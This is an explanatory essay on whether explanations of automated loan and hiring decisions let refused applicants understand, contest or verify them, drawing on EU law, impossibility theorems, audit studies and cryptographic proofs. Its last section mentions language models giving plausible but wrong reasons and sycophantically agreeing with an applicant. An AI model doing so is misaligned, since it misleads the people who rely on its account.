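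Researchers have tried to make compliance more precise by translating the law into measurable properties. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) uses three: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. It determines whether each of the AI Act's explanation duties makes a property mandatory, desirable or optional, then ranks explanation methods by their potential to comply. This could help a deployer rule out unsuitable software, but it can't show whether a particular reader will understand an explanation. The paper notes that the law does not necessarily require fully personalised explanations. They may address an "average" customer as the law defines one, though one expert whom State and colleagues interviewed doubted that such a person exists.

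Progress on connecting the law to the software has been limited. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They found that each area calls for different properties and that current methods do not fully meet the requirements, especially for correctness. A 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most academic work meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) report that most research on explanation methods focuses on technical measures rather than regulatory compliance.

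A well-intentioned deployer therefore has little guidance. It can buy software that scores well on a technical measure, but that measure may not correspond to its legal duty, and fulfilling that duty may not help the person who receives the explanation.

### Experiments with lay people

Researchers test only a minority of explanation methods on people. State and colleagues cite a 2021 survey which found that researchers had validated 21 per cent of counterfactual methods in experiments with human participants, and a 2023 survey which found a share of 20 per cent for explanation methods in general.

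Experiments have found that explanations can improve people's understanding of a model, but don't always help them catch its mistakes. In experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked a total of 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model with few factors were better at predicting its output. But those who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. These participants had nothing personal at stake. A refused applicant has a stronger motive to look for errors and knows their own circumstances, so they might do better, but we shouldn't assume that someone who understands a model can tell when it is wrong.

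Other experiments measure whether people feel fairly treated. In the study with the imaginary driver Sarah, Binns and colleagues compared several styles of explanation for decisions such as loan approvals and insurance quotes. The style affected people's sense of justice mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one, the circumstances of the decision mattered more. Real applicants almost always see only the style the deployer chose. So switching styles may earn a deployer less goodwill than it hopes, and an applicant who is content with an explanation may not know what other explanations they could have received.

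A sense of fairness is also a poor substitute for the outcomes that matter to an affected person, such as finding a wrong entry, deciding sensibly whether to appeal, and winning a justified appeal. An explanation might make someone more satisfied and less likely to appeal, which is good if the decision was sound but bad if the lender had mixed up two files. An experiment that measures only trust can't distinguish between these cases.

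Recent reviews suggest that this gap is still open. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, summarised in Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Artikel von Prof. Peters im Journal Information Systems Frontiers* (2026), examined 107 user experiments. It started from the premise that researchers and practitioners lack a clear understanding of how explanations, people's perceptions and real-world outcomes are connected. Haag's meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), covers people who use AI to help them make decisions, as the loan officer does. The officer may see hundreds of explanations and learn how to read them, whereas the applicant sees one, usually after bad news, and has nobody to ask what it means.

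There is least evidence about letters from live systems. Lenders are best placed to gather more, because they know which customers received which wording, who then asked for a correction, and how many of those corrections changed the decision. A lender could send two versions of its refusal letter, one with the recorded values and one without, and count the errors that recipients of each version find.

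## How much does one explanation prove about the model?

An applicant who is refused a loan may learn very little about the lender's model from an explanation, even if the explanation is exact and honest and the applicant fully understands it. For many complicated models, mathematicians can prove that the explanation supports no firm conclusion about how the model treats anyone else, or even how it would treat the same applicant with slightly different figures.

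### Which models remain possible

Günther and colleagues regard an explanation as a clue that rules out models. An applicant who knows only that the lender uses decision trees has to consider every possible tree. Call this starting collection F, the applicant's record x₀, the lender's actual model f, and its explanation for this applicant E(f, x₀). The score of 510 rules out every model that would have given the applicant a different score. The explanation then rules out every model that would have come with a different explanation:

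F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

Almost any explanation rules out at least one model, so an explanation isn't necessarily useful just because F_explain is smaller than F_predict. For example, a small decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An applicant who learns that the gradient is zero can rule out trees with a step at exactly their own income, but this is useless because a nearly identical tree with the step a cent lower remains possible.

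Günther and colleagues therefore use a stricter test. Pick a random group S of other people, and list all the combinations of scores that the remaining models could give them. An explanation is informative if there is some chance that it shortens this list:

Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the second list contains everything in the first and at least one more item. An explanation is uninformative if the two lists are the same for practically every group of every size. This test is easy to pass, because an explanation only has to restrict the model's behaviour in a tiny region around the applicant, provided that other people could fall within that region. A faithful explanation can still fail the test, as when it simply repeats the score of 510 and so rules out nothing new.

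How much one explanation proves depends on what the applicant already knows about the model. Suppose they know that the invented lender's score is a straight-line formula. The gradient gives them 40 points per thousand euros of income, −2 per percentage point of card use and 5 per year of credit history. Together with the score of 510, these figures determine the lender's formula exactly. But if the model might deviate even slightly from a straight line, the same gradient becomes uninformative, because a tiny deviation can produce any slope at the applicant's own point.

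### Results for four kinds of explanation

Günther and colleagues examine anchors as well as gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals. An anchor consists of a rule that the applicant's record meets, such as "card use above 50 per cent and credit history under three years", and the share of records meeting that rule that get the same decision. A model is differentiable if its output changes smoothly enough to have a gradient everywhere.

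| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable models in general | Models whose gradient has a limited size and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with no exceptions | | Decision trees of any depth |
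| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Differentiable models and decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | | Differentiable models and decision trees of any depth |

The two rows on counterfactuals matter for refusal letters. Most software searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. A letter might say that the applicant would have succeeded with 35 per cent card use. If the lender's model is complicated, this shows only that the model approves that one record, and it might refuse the same person at 34 per cent. If the software guarantees that no closer record would succeed, the applicant also learns that every smaller change would fail, but still not whether 34 per cent would work.

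A graph of two features illustrates the proof for SHAP. Card use is on the horizontal axis, income is on the vertical axis, and the applicant is a dot. Each artificial applicant that SHAP creates has either the real applicant's card use or their income, so it lies on the vertical or horizontal line through the dot. The SHAP explanation depends only on the model's outputs along these two lines and its average output over the whole graph.

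Other people almost certainly lie off the cross, because their income and card use both differ at least slightly from the applicant's. A deep enough tree can have a tiny box around each of them, with any score in each box. Changing the scores in some empty part of the map can then restore the original average. The applicant's score and SHAP values stay exactly the same, even though everyone else's scores have changed.

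Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation of a given kind is uninformative for a broad class of models, any finite number of them is too (for anchors, the proof requires that the rules don't overlap). Even if a consumer group collected a thousand refusal letters from the same lender, a sufficiently complicated model could match them all and still treat the next applicant in any way.

### When reading an attribution is no better than guessing

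Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a person can tell from an attribution if a little more income would raise or lower their score, which is closer to what an applicant wants to know.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the feature contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's effect.

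Imagine a fixed rule for turning the income attribution into an answer, "raises" or "lowers". Its specificity is the chance of a correct answer when more income really raises the score, and its sensitivity is the chance of a correct answer when more income lowers it, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every such rule satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

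A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "raises" scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination than these.

The theorem has three conditions. The feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value. Some of the baseline data must lie outside the small range the applicant is asking about. The set of possible models must include ones that combine any given behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but simple linear formulas do not. Decision trees don't strictly meet it either, because their outputs change in steps rather than along slopes, but the results of Günther and colleagues cover them.

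The failure occurs because the attribution depends on how the model behaves both near the applicant and near the baseline, which may be far away. For any contribution and any behaviour near the applicant, there is a model that produces both. So a contribution of zero for income doesn't show that the model ignores small changes in income, and a positive one doesn't show that more income would help.

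Attributions can go wrong in ordinary cases as well as in these worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of one-feature curves too simple for the main theorem to apply. When they chose a curve at random, the attribution had the opposite sign to the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

### Why an explanation is weak evidence in a dispute

An applicant who wants to overturn a refusal might look for something absurd in the explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example when they trained a decision tree on German credit data. The tree refused an applicant who requested a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight, which suggests that asking for more money improved the applicant's chances.

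Freiesleben and colleagues show that a refusal can be correct even when the model approved a very similar applicant, though most people would conclude that it was wrong. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50 per cent, but its model doubles the true chance for weaker applicants. An applicant with a true chance of 20 per cent gets an estimate of 40 per cent and is refused. Another with a true chance of 26 per cent gets an estimate of 52 per cent and is approved. The model has treated them inconsistently, but the wrong decision was to approve the second applicant, so the first has no grounds for a reversal.

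They arrange the possible findings from weakest to strongest:

1. The model's estimate is wrong for some record close to the applicant's.
2. The decision is wrong for some record close to the applicant's.
3. The decision is wrong for this applicant, given accurate data and the lender's own threshold.
4. The decision is wrong about this applicant, who would in fact have repaid.

According to the proofs, counterfactuals, LIME and anchors can establish only the first two findings, and only when the applicant's common-sense expectation is correct. That expectation may be wrong, because a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income can go with unstable self-employment. Nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, so a mistake on a similar case is weak evidence about the applicant's own decision.

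Freiesleben and colleagues chose this example to be striking. They picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual and let the tree grow without any limit. That tree was right in 68 per cent of test cases and refused 26.4 per cent of the good borrowers, while a much smaller tree was right in 73 per cent and refused only 7.1 per cent. A lender that tested its model properly would probably not use the larger tree.

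Their argument is logically convincing, but an appeal doesn't require mathematical proof. They themselves expect most disputes to end in negotiation. A reviewer who learns that asking for slightly more money would have secured approval should look at the case again, even if the explanation doesn't justify a different decision.

They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a different decision, none of which comes from a standard explanation:

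- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point for training. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that are equally well supported, and 40 of them would approve the applicant. Whatever the right answer is, at least 40 of the 100 models are wrong about this person. This shows that the refusal was partly a matter of luck, although in this example the majority still supports it.
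- **A wrong entry in the record.** If the applicant proves the true value and the model would approve them with it, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model.
- **Relevant facts that the model never considered.** A student accused of cheating by software can produce early drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal predictions, taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, a lender has no model for whatever documents an applicant might send, so somebody has to judge how much they matter.

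Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this. The right to give one's own view fits the third kind of evidence, and they read the right to an explanation broadly enough to include how much models disagree. The EU's Court of Justice has not endorsed this interpretation. The researchers also accept that training and checking many models, and answering every submission, would cost lenders money.

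### What one explanation leaves unknown

An explanation can't show whether the input data were correct. Suppose two applicants have identical records, each containing a court judgment for an unpaid debt. The first applicant really has such a judgment, but the lender has confused the second with a debtor of the same name. The software receives the same data for both, so it returns the same output and explanation. The second applicant might notice the stranger's judgment in the explanation letter, but a duplicate entry in a credit history is harder to spot because every item is familiar.

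One explanation also can't show whether the lender treats similar people alike. SHAP compares the applicant with the baseline, not with the neighbour who earns the same and got the loan. A counterfactual can show that the model would treat one very similar imaginary person differently, but that is true of any lender with a cut-off. The invented lender refuses someone with 559 points and approves someone with 560, and few people would call that discrimination. Someone would have to compare the lender's decisions on many real applicants to find out whether it generally treats similar people alike.

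A protected trait, such as ethnicity, can affect the result through another factor. If the lender doesn't record ethnicity, the explanation can't include an attribution for it. Suppose the lender adds postcode to its formula, and an applicant's postcode lowers their score by 30 points. The attribution would be −30 whether the postcode predicted missed payments because a large local employer had closed or mattered mainly because it separated one ethnic group from another. Freiesleben and colleagues note that removing the protected trait from a model is often not enough, because the trait can still affect the result through other factors. Testing for this problem requires data on how the model's decisions and errors differ between groups, which one applicant's explanation doesn't contain.

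Related factors also make it hard to say how much any single one of them mattered. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are strongly related, no method can use a single model to rank them all in a way that is both faithful to that model and stable when it is retrained. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features fail even for very simple functions if they contain just one group of related features, and that attributions to whole groups can work. A lender could therefore report one contribution for "postcode and housing" more reliably than two separate ones, though the applicant still wouldn't know why the group mattered.

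Finally, the explanation doesn't show whether the rule is justified. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately take the lender's aims and threshold as given, and ask only whether the decision is correct by those standards. They acknowledge that this excludes a whole class of objections. If past lenders discriminated, the data may reflect it, and a model trained on that data can make decisions that are statistically correct but unfair. Even with the invented lender's complete formula, an applicant couldn't tell whether the rule is fair, but they would have something specific to object to.

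### How far the theorems reach

Both sets of theorems concern what a person can conclude with certainty, or in the worst case, across a whole class of models. They don't show that a particular lender's explanations are wrong. Günther and colleagues let the applicant exclude a model, even a bizarre one, only if it contradicts the explanation. A real applicant could reasonably assume that the lender isn't using a bizarre model, such as one that draws tiny boxes around its other customers. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future research.

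In practice, developers normally limit the depth of their trees, and SHAP is informative for trees with a known maximum depth. This offers an applicant only limited reassurance, because a single tree that reproduced a whole gradient-boosted model could be very deep even if the model's own trees were small. The applicant would also need to know the depth limit, which refusal letters don't include. And an explanation counts as "informative" if it rules out anything at all, even if it rules out nothing the applicant cares about.

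The picture of the cross assumes that people almost never share an exact value, but thousands of people in a lender's files may have exactly two years of credit history. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative for a simplified model that divides each feature into a fixed number of bands, roughly as a traditional scorecard does. SHAP becomes uninformative again when such a model has two features that always move together and its average output is already known. The model's scores for feature combinations that no real person has can then produce any SHAP values.

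Experiments suggest that the problem affects trained models as well as invented ones. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals, and varied each feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data.

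Part of the poor result on direction probably comes from the test's assumption that a high attribution means raising the feature would raise the output. That assumption fails even for the invented lender's formula, as with the −20 for income in the earlier example. Someone who knew the baseline and knew that the formula was linear could correct for this. An ordinary applicant reading "income: −20" knows neither, so the test may be a fair imitation of how they would interpret it.

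Cheon and colleagues examined how useful explanations would be to people refused credit. For a gradient-boosted model, 32.3 per cent of SHAP explanations highlighted card use, but changing it alone could have led to approval in only 10.7 per cent of those cases. Monthly income appeared in 48.1 per cent, and changing it could have worked in 20.6 per cent of those. Fewer than 7 per cent of SHAP and LIME explanations highlighted even one feature that could reverse the refusal, worked consistently in one direction and matched what people would expect.

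An explanation without any guarantee can still be useful on average. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose measuring an explanation's value by how much it improves performance on a specific decision task. They separate the best improvement anyone could achieve with the explanation from the improvement people actually achieve. By this standard, a list of factors that led many applicants to find wrong entries would be valuable even if it were mathematically uninformative about the model. Günther and colleagues see no great harm in using such explanations to explore data or debug code, where a wrong hunch has minor consequences. A refused applicant, however, may spend a year acting on a wrong hunch.

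Lenders could also make explanations informative by adding facts about the model's stability. Günther and colleagues prove this for gradients. Suppose the invented lender switches to a complicated model and tells the applicant that, at their current card use of 60 per cent, each percentage point lowers their score by 2 points. The lender also guarantees that, between 55 and 65 per cent, this rate changes by at most 0.08 for every percentage point. The applicant can then be certain that reducing card use to 55 per cent, with everything else unchanged, would add between 9 and 11 points. Without the guarantee, the rate of 2 might hold only at exactly 60 per cent.

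The added fact has to suit both the explanation and the question. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) certifies that the model's prediction stays the same when the software adds further features, up to a set number, to those the explanation selected. This supports the choice of features for one record, but it doesn't show what would happen if the applicant's card use fell. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies to SHAP and integrated gradients if the only added fact is a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

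The same limit on how fast the output can change makes it possible to get an answer by running the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the features do, and someone wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five runs at randomly chosen values would detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features changing together, they put the number of runs at roughly 20,000. A lender can easily run the model that many times, but an applicant who has only a letter can't run it at all.

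## Can the affected person check that an explanation is true?

A refused applicant usually cannot check whether the reasons in the letter are the real ones. The lender wrote the letter and has the model, the explanation software and the file, and it is also the organisation the applicant may want to challenge.

### A conflict of interest

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative from adversarial uses of explanations. An engineer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation available, and a company that builds skin cancer software wants similarly revealing explanations for the doctors who use it. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant might use the explanation to show that the bank discriminated. The bank therefore benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest,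 and it chooses the method, settings and baseline.

This would matter less if every decision had one correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that decisions by complicated models have none, because every method rests on its own choices about what to measure. A bank can therefore pick the answer it likes best without writing anything false. Their experiments on small public datasets give an idea of how much choice it has:

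- For one person in US census data, SHAP gave age a large role in the model's income prediction. A method based on counterfactuals put capital gains first.
- More than 100 different counterfactuals existed for each applicant in the German credit data.
- Two kinds of model agreed on 94 per cent of predictions about diabetes patients, but their SHAP attributions could differ considerably even where the predictions agreed.
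- In an artificial dataset with two groups of people, changing the baseline from one group to everybody moved almost the whole attribution from one factor to another.

They also trained a model on breast cancer data with randomly assigned diagnoses, so it learned nothing useful and was right only 36 per cent of the time. Its SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart from those of a properly trained model that was right 96 per cent of the time.

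These experiments show what a deployer could do but don't measure how often deployers do it. Other research has shown that deployers can deliberately make explanations misleading. But a lender's interests don't always conflict with the applicant's. A lender that rejects a good customer because of a wrong entry should want to know. The conflict is sharpest when the true reason for a decision is illegal or commercially valuable.

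A duty to give reasons might also improve the decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: better decisions, due process, respect for human agency, and the decision-maker's authority. They argue that explanations of AI decisions serve only the last well, because the other three depend on a human decision-maker who feels pressure to justify the outcome. This seems a little too pessimistic, because the people who build a model can feel that pressure too. The Wells Fargo researchers, for example, restricted their network partly so that it would not produce absurd reasons for refusal.

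Bordt and colleagues found no general duty to explain AI decisions in the GDPR or in the AI Act, which was then still a draft. They pointed out that the usual aims of such a duty, including building trust and helping people contest decisions, depend on the explanations being true. The EU's Court of Justice has since required organisations to explain the procedure they "actually applied", but it gave recipients no separate right to proof that the explanation is true.

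### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the affected person to someone a nightclub bouncer turns away, supposedly for wearing white shoes. The person can check that their shoes are white and that the reason fits the decision, but not whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes or only people of a certain skin colour. The paper proves that a single explanation from a model the person can't inspect never rules out this kind of hidden discrimination.

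A guest turned away for wearing white shoes would have good reason to doubt the bouncer after seeing someone else admitted in white shoes. For a lender, the equivalent evidence is a pair of applicants who match on every permitted factor but receive different decisions. To measure how rare such pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit data. They took 50 customers' records, swapped sensitive details between them and counted how often the decision changed.

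Exchanging employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign status all at once changed 4.25 per cent of decisions. Exchanging only sex and marital status changed 0.27 per cent. By their calculation, a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99 per cent confident that the model didn't use these details. (The simplest formula, which gives every pair the same independent chance of exposing the model, puts the numbers lower, at about 106 and 1,700.)

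A company can run such tests on its own model in seconds, but an applicant would have to submit hundreds of loan applications with false details. Many lenders count recent applications against people, and a service can also limit how many requests it accepts from one user.

Loan refusal letters are hard to prove false because they usually give only the main reasons. If a letter cites an applicant's card use, and a friend with the same card use gets a loan, the letter may still be true, since the friend may earn more.

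### Pooling many people's letters

A consumer group could collect letters from thousands of applicants and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many it would need. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model f within some region R around the applicant. The explanation's error is the share of people in that region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

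error = Pr( g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R )

An auditor who sees only people's records, decisions and explanations tries to estimate how many of the explanations have an unacceptably large error. To test one applicant's explanation, the auditor needs records and decisions for other people it applies to. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 decision letters, and one of them contains the rule "we refuse people with card use above 50 per cent and less than three years of credit history". If one applicant in ten fits that description, the auditor can check the rule against about 1,000 of the other letters. If a narrower rule covers only one applicant in a million, there is about a 1 per cent chance that even one other letter is relevant.

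Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of letters must grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With too few letters, every auditing procedure gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. Combining weak evidence from many small regions doesn't remove this requirement.

The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when a model uses many features. In one artificial example with d features, a straight-line explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, that share is less than one person in a billion.

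Real credit data may not behave like this example, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check simple rules in tables with few features. Their result doesn't cover SHAP, because an attribution doesn't specify a region or a rule for the people in it. This hardly helps a consumer group, since an attribution contains almost nothing that the other letters could contradict. Even if every explanation passed the audit, the letters could mislead in other ways. For complicated models, any finite number of honest explanations may be uninformative.

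*XAudit* (2022) reports more encouraging results on a related task, in which an auditor uses explanations to investigate the model. In its experiments, explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries the auditor needed. However, it leaves to future research the problem of incorrect explanations, which are the main worry when the auditor doesn't trust the company.

People can still find faults by pooling their explanation letters. If two applicants' letters listed the same details but their decisions differed, that would be strong evidence that the letters leave something out. The same wrong entry in several people's letters could point to a faulty data supplier. But even if the letters don't contradict each other, the explanations may not be true.

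### Three tests with three different winners

Now suppose an honest auditor has full access to the model. The auditor still has to decide how to measure faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues show that common measures can disagree. They examine three, each based on a score s that is higher the more strongly the model supports its decision, in this case a refusal:

- **Infidelity** tests the numbers in an attribution. The auditor changes the applicant's record in various ways, uses the attribution to predict how far the score will fall, and averages the squared errors. A faithful explanation has low infidelity.
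- **Sufficiency** tests a list of named factors. The auditor keeps those factors and resets all the others to the baseline. If the score barely falls, the named factors were enough to support the refusal, so lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** does the reverse. The auditor resets the named factors and keeps the others. A large fall means that the refusal depended on the named factors, so higher is better.

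In symbols, the three measures are:

Infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

Sufficiency = s(full record) − s(named factors only)

Comprehensiveness = s(full record) − s(all factors except the named ones)

In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a model with four factors gives the applicant's full record a score of 20. Resetting the factors one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give the factors different attributions, and each names the two factors to which it attributes the most.

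| Attributions to factors 1 to 4 | Factors named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The first explanation perfectly predicts what happens when one factor changes, but comes last on the other two measures. This is possible because the factors interact. Resetting factor 1 alone lowers the score by 12 points, yet factors 1 and 2 without the others produce a score of only 1.

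Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because they test different claims. "The reasons were card use and credit history" could mean that the refusal depended on those factors, or that they were enough to cause it. Which claim matters should depend on the explanation's purpose. An applicant who wants to know which entries to check for errors probably needs the first claim, which favours comprehensiveness as the measure. A regulator could reasonably choose another measure for another purpose, but it should choose before seeing the results. If the lender chose, it could pick the measure on which its explanations did best. The regulator would also need a rule for choosing the baseline.

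### Access for a regulator

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see an independent auditor with greater access to the model as the only solution. The authority or court that reviews a trade secret claim could have such access, but its task in that review is to decide what the applicant may see.

Bordt and colleagues consider two levels of access. An examiner who can only submit cases and see the results could check whether the explanations are consistent with the decisions. But they argue that this examiner should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for instance by comparing its decisions on different groups of people. An examiner who also has the source code and training data could check that the lender ran the explanation method properly and with sensible settings. This would catch much deliberate cheating, but it would not identify a single correct explanation. Such a review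 also takes skilled staff and time, and the CFPB appears to be conducting fewer examinations.

Testing the model directly is the better way to look for discrimination, but it wouldn't reveal whether a lender's letters give the wrong reasons. A simple software error could cause that even if the model is fair. Applicants act on the reasons they are given, so a regulator should also check a sample of letters.

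An examiner investigating an old refusal also needs to know what the lender ran. A useful log would contain the model version, the applicant's recorded data, the baseline, the explanation method and its settings, and the starting point for any random sampling. If the lender also kept the model, the examiner could repeat the calculation and compare the result with the letter. This wouldn't show that the settings were good, but the lender could no longer choose them after seeing the case.

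A lender could alter its own log, so the examiner needs a way to detect changes. One way is a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that the lender calculates from its model and settings and then publishes. The string reveals nothing about the model, but in practice the lender can't later produce a different model that matches it.

### Cryptographic proofs

A commitment alone doesn't show an applicant that the explanation came from the committed model. A zero-knowledge proof can. With this technique, a company demonstrates that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply it to explanations produced with LIME:

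1. Before any applications arrive, the bank commits to its model. It also commits to the settings of the explanation method or makes them public.
2. The applicant's software sends the application and a random number. The bank combines this with a random number to which it has already committed, and uses the result to generate the altered records that LIME needs. Neither side can therefore choose records that suit it.
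3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the model.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on census data and two credit datasets, using a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. For neural networks and standard LIME, the bank's computation took up to about a minute and a half per explanation, and the applicant's check took about 0.12 seconds. The proof was at most about 13 KB, small enough to attach to an email. They also tested a version of LIME that starts from a nearby record with the opposite decision, which helps when an applicant is so far from the threshold that every similar record gets the same result. This version took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for the equivalent standard version.

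A lender with weeks to send a letter has time for a few minutes of computing. But the test models were tiny, with two layers of 16 units in each neural network and five or six trees in each random forest. Proofs for large language models require much more computing. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an existing system that took 147.7 seconds to prove a response of 64 tokens (words or parts of words). Generating the response took less than a tenth of a second on the same machine. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered proofs of this kind, and concluded that they still require research and development. A typical lending model is far smaller than a leading language model, so the computing required may be less of an obstacle to proofs in lending than the lack of any legal requirement to provide them.

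A valid proof shows that the bank ran the promised method on the committed model, but not that the method is any good. LIME did poorly on complex models in the FinRegLab tests, and a bank could attach a valid proof to an equally poor explanation. Yadav and colleagues treat faithfulness and stability as separate requirements. They also note that their system can't detect whether the bank trained the model dishonestly.

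*ZKBoost* (2026) addresses part of that gap for XGBoost, a popular program for building gradient-boosted trees. Its method lets a company prove that it trained a committed model correctly on a committed dataset, while keeping both secret. The dataset could still be inaccurate or reflect past discrimination. *ZK-SR117* (2026) extends proofs to fair-lending statistics, which show how a model treats whole groups. It used 409,905 real US mortgage records from 2022, but a simple model with only four features. Such a proof could give an applicant information that no explanation of their own case can, but it wouldn't confirm the reasons in their letter.

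Applicants would also need software to check the proofs, and some assurance that the bank had given everyone the same commitment. A consumer organisation could provide the software, and a regulator could publish the commitments.

The proof also doesn't check whether the applicant's record is accurate, so the invented lender could produce a valid proof for an explanation based on the wrong figure for card use.

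## What changes when a language model takes part in the decision?

The invented lender's formula turns three numbers into one, whereas a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, works with text. An organisation can therefore give it a whole job application and ask for a decision with reasons. Those reasons may be wrong, even though they are usually fluent and specific, unlike the vague replies that led to fines in Berlin and Hamburg.

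An employer might use a language model to read and rank applications. A conventional model can use only the fields in an applicant's record, but a language model's output can depend on anything in the text, including a first name or a formal tone, even if nobody at the employer intended this. The output can also vary by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, notes that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input.

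A lender might instead keep its formula and have a language model turn the attributions into a letter. This doesn't change the decision, but the letter can leave out a factor, reverse a factor's effect or add a reason the formula never used.

The lender might also let applicants question a chatbot. If the chatbot can't run the formula, it has to guess what would have happened with other figures. It may also agree too readily with the applicant, a tendency known as sycophancy. *From Plausible to Actionable* lists sycophancy among the causes of coherent but misleading explanations. If a chatbot agrees that a refusal was a mistake, that is therefore only weak evidence that it was.

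### What the providers' APIs return

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. An employer might want to compare this reasoning with the reasons in the answer, but the leading commercial providers don't return it. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but with Anthropic's current models they have to request it. OpenAI has a similar policy for the models it hosts. According to *Gemini thinking*, Google's API returns only the final output by default, and the optional summaries may be empty for simple requests.

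| Provider | Full reasoning | Summary | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | On request for current models | Always empty in its OpenAI-compatible interface |
| OpenAI | Only with its open-weight gpt-oss models | On request | According to users, only with reasoning switched off |
| Google | No | On request, sometimes empty | Not mentioned in its guide to reasoning |

Token probabilities show how likely the model was to write each word or part of a word. An employer could use them to see whether "reject" had a probability of 51 or 99 per cent. This is the closest thing a language model has to the invented lender's 510 points out of a required 560. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to using Claude with OpenAI's software, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty. On OpenAI's forum, a customer writes in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5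 models don't support them for reasoning output, and another customer's reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports the same for OpenAI's reasoning models in general. Developers can't switch off reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, so these return no token probabilities if the restriction still applies.

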